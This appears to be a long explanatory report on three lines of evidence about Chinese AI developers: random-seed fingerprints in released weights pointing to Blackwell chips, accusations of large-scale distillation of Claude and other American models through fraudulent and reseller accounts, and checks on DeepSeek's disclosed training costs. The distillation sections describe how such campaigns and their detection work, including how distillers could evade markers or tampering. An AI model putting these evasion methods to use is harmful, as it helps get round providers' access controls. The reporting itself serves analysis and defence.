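On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs, published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The paper uses a different kind of evidence, drawn entirely from weights that the accused companies had released. DePue found patterns matching Blackwell in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper.

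*AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, an analysis by the open-model host Hugging Face, found no public evidence of which chips were used for training in more than 40 percent of cases.

DePue's method depends on how developers produce the random numbers that a model starts with. They use a generator, which turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, uses a generator called Philox when it runs on AI chips.

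An AI chip divides this work among many small processors, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Each processor runs a large number of threads, or workers. PyTorch gives every worker its own stream of numbers, and the workers take turns filling the list of weights. In DePue's simplified example, 48 workers share the job. The first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97, because the other 47 workers fill the places between. With 40 workers, the first worker puts the same three numbers at positions 1, 41 and 81. In general, if there are W workers, the nth number from worker k goes to position

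k + (n − 1) × W

Position 49 therefore holds the first worker's second number if there were 48 workers, but the ninth worker's second number if there were 40. Someone who knows the seed can generate both numbers and learn how many workers there were by checking which one is at position 49.

On a real chip, the number of workers depends on the number of processors. The usual data-centre H100 has 132 processors, a B200 or B300 has 148, and a GB200 or GB300 has 152. Each processor runs 2,048 threads, and each thread is one worker, so an H100 has 270,336 workers and a B300 has 303,104. The first worker's second number therefore goes to position 270,337 on the H100 and position 303,105 on the B300. The method cannot distinguish a B200 from a B300, or an H800 from an H100, because each pair shares the same layout.

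Training adjusts the weights many times but does not erase all of these numbers. A language model has a row of weights for each symbol in its vocabulary, and developers often reserve symbols that never appear in the training data. Training may leave the rows for those symbols unchanged. Other weights change but keep a slight resemblance to their starting values. *SeedPrints*, a separate paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, showed that the seed gives an untrained model small biases in its predictions, which remain statistically detectable throughout training.

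A slight resemblance is enough if there are many weights to compare. The correlation r between two unrelated lists of n random numbers will typically be within about 1/√n of zero. The strength of a match, in standard deviations (sigma), is therefore roughly

r × √n

A correlation of only 0.01 across 100 million weights would give 0.01 × 10,000, or 100 sigma.

DePue did not know the seeds or the layouts, so he searched about six trillion combinations of the two for starting values that matched the published weights. He then tested the best combination on weights he had left out of the search. A false match might fit the weights used in the search, but it would be very unlikely to fit the others.

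### Testing the method

A search of six trillion tries should produce seven or eight 7-sigma matches by chance, since one occurs about every 800 billion tries. DePue estimated that the strongest accidental match would reach about 8 sigma. The strongest result for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test he reports reached 20. Those figures rule out luck, but they would mean little if DePue had misunderstood how PyTorch fills in the weights, so he also ran PyTorch on real chips.

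He took 469 rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and tried to regenerate them on a B300 with unmodified PyTorch. The chip reproduced 445 of them bit for bit. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that 16 more rows were highly correlated and that training had partly changed the other eight. An H100 produced no such matches. For DeepSeek-V3, an older model that the company said it had trained on H800s, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed.

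DeepSeek used the same seed for both models, so the seed cannot explain why one matched the older chip and the other the newer one. When DePue changed the seed by one, the matches disappeared. They also broke down when he changed the processor and thread counts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

There is less physical evidence for Kimi K3. DePue rented a GB200 and reproduced all 13 surviving rows he tested. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report, describes the match as a very high correlation, which is weaker than the exact copies DePue obtained for V4-Flash. DePue reports no match on a physical Blackwell chip for the other four models, so the statistical search is the only evidence for them.

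The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware. That record is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an error rate of up to about 12 percent. But the readings for Chinese models also form a plausible history, and an unreliable method would probably have given more jumbled results. Each of the four companies appears to move from Hopper to Blackwell, and none of the main models listed shows a return to Hopper. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still match Hopper. Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on a different kind of chip, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in it.

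One other chip, AMD's MI300X, can leave the same pattern. It has 304 processors, and a real one reproduced the Blackwell layouts when DePue left only 148 or 152 of them active. He could rule out AMD for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips do some of the arithmetic slightly differently. Among 377 surviving values for which the two companies' chips produce different results, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD.

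This test did not rule out an AMD chip for the other five models. But a developer using one would have had to disable about half of each chip in the same unusual way across the machines that created the weights, which DePue considers very unlikely. The United States also restricts exports of the AMD chip to China, so even if a Chinese developer had used it instead of Nvidia chips, the question of how the developer obtained restricted hardware would remain.

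Outside checking has been limited. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently confirmed his results, but he has not named them. A 14 November analysis by New Runtime, cited by Soha, found that the public code came with data for only five sets of weights, and none for V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro. New Runtime also found that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. According to Kasanmascheff, DePue offers reviewers his scripts, sample rows and test outputs on request.

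A sceptic in Beijing will probably give little weight to unnamed employees of two American competitors, but can check the fingerprint evidence by downloading DeepSeek's weights, installing PyTorch and renting a B300. DeepSeek could run the same test and, if the match were false, publish the failed result. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* found no comment from any of the four companies in the coverage it reviewed. Their silence is weak evidence, because even an innocent company has reasons to say nothing when it faces possible sanctions.

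### Estimating the number of chips

The pattern identifies the type of chip but not the number used. To estimate the number, DePue calculated the training compute as 6 × active parameters × training tokens. He then divided it by the compute one chip could supply at 35 percent utilisation over two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed.

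The published estimates for the newer models soon changed.

| Model | Processors per chip | Chips, in a version dated 12 November | Chips, in later press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 148 | 1,000–1,500 | No separate figure |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 152 | 2,000–2,500 | 3,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 152 | 2,000–3,000 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 148 | 500–600 | No separate figure |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | 152 | 1,100–1,650 | No separate figure |
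| All five | | 6,600–9,250 (sum of the above) | About 12,000 |

The table leaves out the sixth model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, because Moonshot appears to have made it by training K3 further. The higher figures appear in coverage from 13 November onwards, so they probably come from a revision. DePue's cost estimate for each of the largest clusters also rose, from $150–200 million to the $200–300 million reported in Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

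The central estimate for K3 rose by 80 percent within days, which is less alarming because DePue had first given a wide range of 1,000 to 8,000 chips for that model. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* gives a range of 7,000 to 22,000 for the revised total. The Vanguard reports that the authors are not confident in the numbers.

The estimates are uncertain because the weights do not show how long a run lasted or how efficiently the chips worked. They also depend on the assumed number format, because a Blackwell chip's rated speed roughly doubles when it calculates with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Estimates this loose could not show that a developer had broken a compute limit, but they suggest that, if the training used Blackwell chips, each run needed at least a few hundred of them, many more than a handful of test machines.

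V4-Flash's layout matches one type of Blackwell and V4-Pro's matches another, so DeepSeek apparently had access to at least two kinds of machine. By DePue's central estimates, the 2,000 chips that The Information reported would not have been enough to train both models at the same time. The shortfall would be smaller if DeepSeek trained them one after the other.

### From starting weights to a broken law

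The fingerprint shows which type of chip created the starting weights. A developer could create them on a few Blackwell servers and then train the model on older chips. Unemployment Labs accepts this and says the fingerprint supports, but does not prove, the inference that the model was trained on Blackwell chips.

Developers usually create the weights on the machines that are about to train them, so the inference is reasonable. As an illustration with invented figures, if developers who train on Blackwell leave such a pattern 80 percent of the time, and developers who train on other chips leave one 5 percent of the time because they happened to start the model on a Blackwell machine, the likelihood ratio is 16. A sceptic who put the chance that a model was trained on Blackwell at 20 percent should then raise it to 80 percent. The 5 percent figure is the most open to dispute, because a developer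 with many Hopper chips and a few new Blackwells might well use both.

Moonshot has released at least one model that combines parts with different histories. Kimi K2.7-Code, which it posted six weeks before K3, consists mostly of weights from the Hopper period but has a small part that matches a B200 or B300. Moonshot may have made that part on newer machines and added it later. A reading from one part of a model therefore doesn't always apply to the whole model.

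If DeepSeek did train V4-Pro on Blackwell chips, the published weights would look the same whether the chips were in Inner Mongolia or Malaysia, but the legal position could be very different. Smuggling the chips into China would break American export rules. Sending them to a Chinese company's data centre in another country may also require a licence, since Commerce Department guidance from May 2026 covers recipients headquartered in China. But Chinese companies can currently rent Blackwell chips abroad legally, as far as Tom's Hardware could tell.

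Either smuggling or renting could supply this many chips. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, Fernholz cites estimates by Epoch AI that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination, and that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia chips in the same period. Stan cites a much lower smuggling estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, but even that estimate, in the hundreds of thousands, is many times DePue's 12,000.

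DePue's results therefore support only part of what the officials said. The February official was apparently right that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell. K3's layout fits Kratsios's claim about GB300 chips, though GB200 chips would produce the same layout. The only evidence that the chips were in Inner Mongolia and Thailand is still the officials' word, and a prosecutor would need to know where the chips were and who had supplied them. The type of chip also doesn't show whether Moonshot distilled an American model.

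How much this gap matters depends on the purpose of the export controls. Fernholz observes that their ostensible goal is to keep Chinese developers from training on the most powerful chips at all. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that it makes no sense to bar Chinese companies from using the chips in China but let them do whatever they want in Malaysia. On that view, DePue's evidence shows a failure of policy even if every company obeyed the law.

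The report's influence on Washington is hard to judge because it appeared in the week that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, amid reports of his relationship with a former executive of a company under US investigation for chip smuggling. Financial Express links lawmakers' demands for tighter controls to those events, so the demands are poor evidence that lawmakers were reacting to the fingerprints.

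### The cost of publishing the method

When DeepSeek published its weights so that people could use its models, it also revealed the type of chip used to create the weights and its habit of reusing a seed. This is collateral inference. DeepSeek cannot undo the disclosure, because anyone who has downloaded V4-Flash can keep running new tests on it. In February, the official had expected DeepSeek to remove the evidence. Either DeepSeek did not know about this trace, or it did not think anyone would find it.

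DePue's publication is just as irreversible, and developers now know how to avoid the test. A company can create its starting weights on a CPU, where PyTorch uses a different random number generator whose output doesn't depend on the AI chip's layout. Some developers already do this, and their models don't carry the fingerprint. A company could also write software that fills in the weights on a Blackwell in the order an H100 would use.

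This second trick weakens evidence that could have helped honest companies. When Alibaba released the models that DePue read as Hopper, it had no obvious reason to fake the pattern. A Hopper reading will be less convincing for a model that a company starts training next year, because the company will know what outsiders are looking for. A Blackwell reading will still be strong evidence, since hardly any company would fake evidence that it had access to chips it isn't supposed to have.

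The method will stop working gradually. Overwriting the rows for unused symbols would remove the exact copies, but weaker traces could survive in the rest of the weights. To be safe, a developer has to change its procedure before a run begins. Runs already under way on 12 November started without that warning, and DePue estimates that the main phase of training lasts two or three months. Models that a company builds by training older weights further, as Moonshot apparently did with K3.1-Pro, may also inherit the pattern.

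The absence of a readable pattern in a new model will not prove that its developer is hiding something. DePue could not recover one from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but the company's paper on that model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), came out in September, two months before his report. DeepSeek might instead have removed the pattern in response to the official's remark in February, or lost it by accident. The paper includes a new method for updating the embedding, the part of the model that holds a row for each symbol, which could have altered rows that earlier training left alone.

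DePue could have kept the method secret and continued testing each new release. This would have been useful to an export-control agency, which could have used a result pointing to Blackwell chips to decide which companies' suppliers to investigate. The agency could then have looked for shipping records or witnesses without mentioning the weights, much as the IAEA can follow up a tip with its own inspection.

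Keeping the method secret would have protected it only until someone else found it. PyTorch's code is public, *SeedPrints* had already shown that traces of the seed last through training, and a routine change in a developer's software could have made the test stop working at any time. Secrecy also wouldn't have helped the public argument, because if DePue had announced only that six models came from Blackwell machines, people would have had to take his word for it, as they had to take the official's in February.

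He might have gained some of the benefits of both publication and secrecy by publishing a hash of his results and revealing the method a year later. That would have proved that he had the results in November 2026 and given him another year to test releases from companies that did not know the method. But nobody could have checked his claim in the meantime, and the government was already threatening sanctions based on evidence that the public could not see. Publication was probably the better choice for a researcher who wanted to settle whether these companies had used Blackwell chips, though an agency that needed to keep watching them would have had more reason to stay silent.

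## The accusations that Chinese labs trained on American models' answers

On 23 February 2026, the same day an unnamed official told Reuters about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training on its Claude models' answers. The accusation was about data, so the chip fingerprints DePue later found could not settle it. Most of the evidence was in American companies' account records. Over the next seven months, the companies and the US government described it in growing detail but did not publish the records.

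### From a memo to a list of models

OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier in a memo to a House of Representatives committee on China. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. OpenAI's wording was cautious. It wrote that it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts" by DeepSeek to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026).

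In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000, less than 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

Anthropic also says it identified the companies by comparing network addresses, payment methods and the technical information attached to requests. It says it traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

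On 23 April Michael Kratsios wrote in a White House memorandum that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Tribune's *US flags industrial-scale AI model distillation by Chinese firms*. He promised to share information with American developers and to explore ways of holding the foreign entities accountable. The memo named no company and contained less evidence than Anthropic had already published. A State Department cable, described in TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*, then named the same three companies that Anthropic had named. In July Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3.

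On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published the fullest account, a joint advisory (AA26-251A) on the distillation of American models by Chinese developers. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) to the three companies already accused. For each company, they listed the American models it had used and the skills it was after, such as programming or legal work. They put the total at billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

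### What an account log can establish

Anthropic's records show requests and answers. To believe the accusation, a reader must also accept that one organisation sent the requests, that this organisation was the accused company, that the company trained on the answers, and that the training made a real difference.

The records are good evidence for the first step. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts are hard to explain without coordination.

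Linking the accounts to a company is harder, because the Chinese companies often reached Claude through resellers. Anthropic found one reseller network with more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic therefore could not attribute all of such a network's traffic to one company, and would have had to sort it request by request. It has not explained how it did this, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 16 million exchanges might have come from unrelated customers.

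The logs cannot establish that a company trained on Claude's answers, because Anthropic cannot see what happens to an answer after Claude sends it. The recipient might use it to compare Claude with its own model, or for ordinary work. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its own software. That could break Anthropic's terms even if MiniMax never trained a model on Claude's answers.

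The requests from DeepSeek's accounts help show how DeepSeek may have used Claude's answers. Some were for the reasoning behind finished answers, which is valuable training material and has few other obvious uses. Others were for grading work against a rubric, as a judge would in trial-and-error training. DeepSeek might have kept only the grades from these. If so, an inspector who searched its training data for Claude's sentences would find none from the grading, even though the grades had shaped the model.

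Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader is 95 percent sure a given company sent the requests. The reader puts the chance that the company trained a particular model on the answers at 80 percent if it sent the requests, and the chance that the answers improved the model substantially at 50 percent if it trained on them. The chance that all three claims are true is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 38 percent. Anthropic's records are much stronger evidence that companies broke its access rules than of what went into a training run.

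### Traces of Claude in Kimi K3

The finished model can supply some of the missing evidence. Soon after Moonshot unveiled K3, users shared a screenshot in which the model called itself Claude. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI-safety group Redwood Research, then analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them. Moonshot has since published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat the test.

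K3 probably learned the name from text that Claude wrote, but that text may not have come from fraudulent accounts. People post conversations with Claude online, and a developer that collects web pages will collect some of them. Comparing K3 with models whose developers used similar web data but did not distil Claude would help tell the two sources apart, but nobody can be sure which models those are.

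NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who wrote that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, before Fable 5 had been available long enough for anyone to distil it. If that is true, Fable's answers probably played little part in the long first phase of training, though Moonshot could still have used them in the shorter rounds that follow. Anthropic's records would show when the requests for Fable's answers arrived, but neither Anthropic nor Kratsios has published those dates.

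Anthropic could get closer to proof by planting a marker in the answers it gives suspected accounts. Suppose those answers followed a secret pattern in 1,000 arbitrary choices between two equally natural phrases. A model that had never seen the answers should match the pattern about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16. If a new Chinese model matched it 600 times, that would be more than six standard deviations above chance. Publishing a hash of the pattern in advance would show sceptics that Anthropic had not chosen it to fit the model.

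Anthropic's February statement reports no such test. Revealing one would also use up the marker, since the accused company could then filter it out.

### Checking the September advisory

Some of the advisory's details conflict with public release dates. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models, including all four versions of Claude listed, came out after R1, so they cannot have helped to train the original V3 or R1.

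The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek released during 2025. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released at the end of September 2025, which is hard to call mid-2025.

The list for Moonshot has problems too. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models on it, but one is listed twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and by its nickname, "Nano Banana". OpenAI released the weights of another, gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use them. These mistakes suggest that somebody compiled the lists from raw records, such as model names in requests, without much checking. The accusation may still be true, but any single entry may be unreliable.

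| Claim | What the accusers published | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated accounts had over 16 million exchanges with Claude | Totals for three companies and one approximate prompt | Nothing directly, though other American developers can search their own records |
| The accounts worked for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | The kinds of evidence used, such as network addresses | Nothing |
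| DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on twelve American models | The models' names and a range of dates | Release dates, which rule out at least eight for the original versions |
| Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's answers | Statements by Kratsios and the agencies | K3's weights, for traces of Claude |
| The Chinese government probably knew | A statement by the agencies | Nothing |

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present the Chinese government's awareness of the distillation as an inference and offer no direct evidence that Beijing directed it.

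The advisory deserves some weight because three agencies signed it under their own names, and so risk more than an anonymous official does. But it is only partly independent of Anthropic's statement. SecureWorld notes that the agencies draw on industry disclosures about large reseller networks, and they also repeat the story of MiniMax switching models within 24 hours. Anthropic and the agencies are probably not separate sources for that episode.

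Repetition has also made the evidence sound firmer. In April, Kratsios wrote only that the government had information "indicating" the campaigns. By June, a report from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, said his memo had "found" them.

### How much the answers were worth

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, and they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone is weak evidence for that claim. If Claude's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would total about 16 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a 20-trillion-token training set. DeepSeek's share would be 150 million tokens.

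But a company would probably save answers from a stronger model for the later rounds of training, where a small number of good examples can greatly change a model's behaviour. In 2025 DeepSeek published small models that it had made much better at reasoning by training them on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would be more than enough for such training. DeepSeek's 150,000 could help with particular skills but could hardly account for a whole frontier model.

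Outside researchers have doubted the charge against K3 in particular. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that they cited the lack of evidence and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can invent a better design and also train it on a competitor's answers. Kratsios conceded in his April memo that distilled models may not fully match the originals and may look comparable only on selected tests.

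Anthropic says the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open models now perform about as well as closed American ones released four to seven months earlier, whereas for most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. This narrowing cannot be used to tell whether Anthropic is right. Distillation would help explain it, but so would better research or the Blackwell chips. Separating these causes would require training the same model with and without the American answers, which only the developer can do.

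### Denials and the defence of ordinary practice

China's government has rejected the accusations without answering them in detail. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Even an innocent company would struggle to offer more than a denial, because it would have to prove that certain data was absent from its training.

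A stronger defence is that distillation is common practice. Anthropic acknowledges that American developers routinely train small models on the answers of their own large ones. CyberScoop says that AI companies and open-source groups also distil other developers' models in legitimate work. It also notes that authors and artists are suing American companies for allegedly training on their work illegally. Fortune (2026) also asked where industry-standard practice begins.

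The accusers reply that they object to how the companies got the answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid what it says the three companies did. The agencies also describe distillation as legitimate and useful in general. This reply answers the charge of hypocrisy about technique, but it is weaker against the authors, who could make much the same objection to how American developers obtained their books.

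The defence makes a verifier's task harder, because finding Claude's text in a company's training data would not prove wrongdoing without some record of how the text got there.

There is little sign that publicity made the accused companies stop. OpenAI suggested in its February memo that its earlier attempts to block distillation had not ended it (Taipei Times, 2026). The agencies describe activity by Z.AI up to mid-2026, months after Anthropic's statement, and Anthropic later accused Alibaba of the largest campaign against Claude so far. If these later claims are right, public accusations were not much of a deterrent. But nobody has published comparable counts for the months before and after February, so the activity may have slowed or grown. The rise from three named companies to six could also be because investigators were looking harder.

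### What the warnings gave away

The September advisory gives American companies signs to look for. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several, such as accounts that run day and night with no human pattern of use and new subscriptions that reach their limit almost immediately. A small cloud company with no specialists in this kind of abuse can search its own records for these patterns the same day. The signs may also help it recognise a campaign that had looked like ordinary business because the company saw only a fraction of the traffic.

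The accused companies can also learn from this list which of their habits drew attention and, by omission, which may not have. DeepSeek learned from Anthropic's statement that Anthropic could trace accounts to individual researchers, and MiniMax learned that Anthropic had watched it collect data for an unreleased model. Anthropic is unlikely to see either company's activity so clearly again.

Defenders lose less by disclosing the signs they look for than a spy agency loses by exposing an informant, because some of those signs follow from the purpose of the activity. A company that wants millions of answers has to ask millions of questions, and it will focus them on the skills it wants its own model to learn. Disguising this costs money or means collecting fewer answers.

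The agencies also advise developers to alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, for example by shortening the reasoning or sending the requests to a weaker model. They would exempt safety researchers and outside evaluators from the secrecy. Because this advice is public, companies that distil now have reason to test every batch of answers for tampering, which adds to their costs but makes the measure less effective.

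Honest customers may suffer too. The Next Web objects that every false alarm means an ordinary user gets worse answers without knowing it. If distillers are rare, many of the flagged accounts would be false alarms. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 1,000 of which are used to collect training data, and its detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so only about one flagged account in twelve would belong to a distiller. Stricter identity checks avoid this problem but put off customers. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described a general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

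Developers can keep much of the benefit of these indicators, at less risk, by sharing them privately. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging data on distillation in April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to The Insider. This resembles giving intelligence to a closed inspectorate, except that all the members compete with the accused. Their agreement can improve their defences, but it will not persuade anyone in Beijing. According to SecureWorld, the agencies call for much wider sharing but do not specify who would organise it or what legal protection participants would have.

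### The evidence in the export-control debate

Lawmakers in Washington were receptive to the accusations. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the committee that received OpenAI's memo, responded that Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models. On 22 April, the day before Kratsios's memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require assessments of such campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. A public list would make accurate attribution much more important, because a company wrongly placed on it would have no access to the logs used as evidence against it.

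The government could also use the accusations to act against Chinese developers without attacking open models in general. Axios observed in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) that the administration was defending open-weight models the same week it accused Moonshot of theft. American businesses and researchers rely on such models, so restricting all of them would have caused problems at home.

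Anthropic used its own evidence to argue for chip controls. It said people had taken Chinese developers' rapid progress as proof that the controls were failing, when much of that progress came from American models. It also argued that limiting chips limits distillation, because distilling on a large scale takes advanced chips. FDD (2026), however, concluded from OpenAI's memo that Chinese companies use distillation to get around the controls.

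These arguments are in tension. If training on a few million answers can replace a great deal of computing, chip controls protect the American lead less than their supporters hope. If the answers save only a little computing, chips matter more, but distillation cannot explain much of China's progress. Anthropic's argument is strongest if the saving falls between these extremes, and its account logs cannot show whether it does. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and had long supported export controls, so a sceptic would want the missing evidence before accepting its explanation.

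In the September advisory, the agencies addressed the same dispute over China's progress. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation, but they did not estimate that cost.

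## DeepSeek's published account of its own training costs

The $5.6 million figure that the agencies called misleading comes from a paper DeepSeek published in December 2024 with its V3 model. The company volunteered the type and number of its chips and how long they had run, which many developers do not disclose. Outsiders can check some of these figures against each other and against the model's published weights.

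### The figures for V3 and R1

According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final rounds of training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get a training cost of $5.576 million.

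In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained by trial and error to reason through problems before answering. The first paper on R1 did not include its training cost or hardware. heise online's *Deepseek-R1* reports that DeepSeek supplied both during peer review at the journal *Nature*, which published the revised paper that September.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing examples took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek also wrote that it had used A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for preparatory experiments on a smaller model. According to a Reuters story carried by CTV News, DeepSeek had never before acknowledged owning A100s.

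The $294,000 covered only turning V3's base model into R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains this, but its subheading gives $300,000 as the cost of making the model. The published costs of V3 and R1 add up to about $5.9 million.

| | V3 | R1 (on top of V3) | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 37 billion | 49 billion |
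| Pre-training tokens | 14.8 trillion | None added | 33 trillion |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | 512 H800s, plus A100s for preparation | Not given |
| Chip-hours | 2,788,000 | 147,000 | Not given |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.576 million | $294,000 | Not given |

### Checking the numbers against each other

The compute formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for V3's pre-training. The declared 2.788 million chip-hours are about 10 billion chip-seconds, so each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion FLOP per second. Counting only the pre-training hours raises this to about 340 trillion. An H800 can reach about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek's chips would have run at roughly a third of their peak, which is normal for a large run.

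DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, however, and an H800's 8-bit peak is about twice its 16-bit peak. It kept attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, and some other operations at higher precision. The chips' true utilisation was therefore between 17 and 35 percent. Slow connections between chips could explain a low figure. According to the V3 report, moving data between machines would have added about as much time as the calculations took if DeepSeek had not overlapped the two.

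Anyone can confirm the number of parameters from DeepSeek's published design. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts them layer by layer. Most layers have about 11.5 billion parameters, nearly all in 257 blocks called experts, only nine of which are used for each token. The layers add up to 671 billion parameters, with about 37 billion active for each token, which matches DeepSeek's figures. Readers have only DeepSeek's statement for the numbers of tokens and chip-hours.

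The check rules out some false claims. Even at its full 8-bit speed, an H800 cluster would have needed about 460,000 chip-hours for this pre-training, so a claim of 300,000 could not have been true. But sceptics suspect that DeepSeek used more computing than it declared, and the check is much weaker against that. If the company had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens in 5.3 million chip-hours, it could have reported half of each number, and the calculated speed per chip would have been the same.

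A similar calculation for R1-Zero is even less precise. DeepSeek reports 10,400 training steps with 512 answers each, so its reported chip-hours work out to about 69 chip-seconds per answer. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, and generating and training on each token took ten operations per active parameter, the chips would have run at about 5 percent of their 16-bit peak. This low rate is not suspicious, because chips are inefficient at generating text one token at a time. But a claim of half or twice as many hours would have looked about as plausible.

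### Research that the cost leaves out

The V3 report states that its cost figure excludes earlier research and experiments, some of which it describes. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and compared them with versions trained at 16 bits. The larger model was similar in size to DeepSeek's earlier V2, which has 21 billion active parameters. By the compute formula, training both versions of the larger model would have taken about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8 percent of V3's pre-training compute.

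DeepSeek also trained V3 on answers from an early model in the R1 series. The 5,000 chip-hours listed for V3's final training almost certainly leave out the compute used to create that model, since R1-Zero alone later took 101,000 chip-hours.

The price is uncertain too. TechRadar's *A look at the unbelievable Nvidia GPU* quotes The Next Platform, a trade publication, as saying it has no idea whether $2 an hour is the going rate in China. DeepSeek labelled the rate an assumption, and readers can substitute another.

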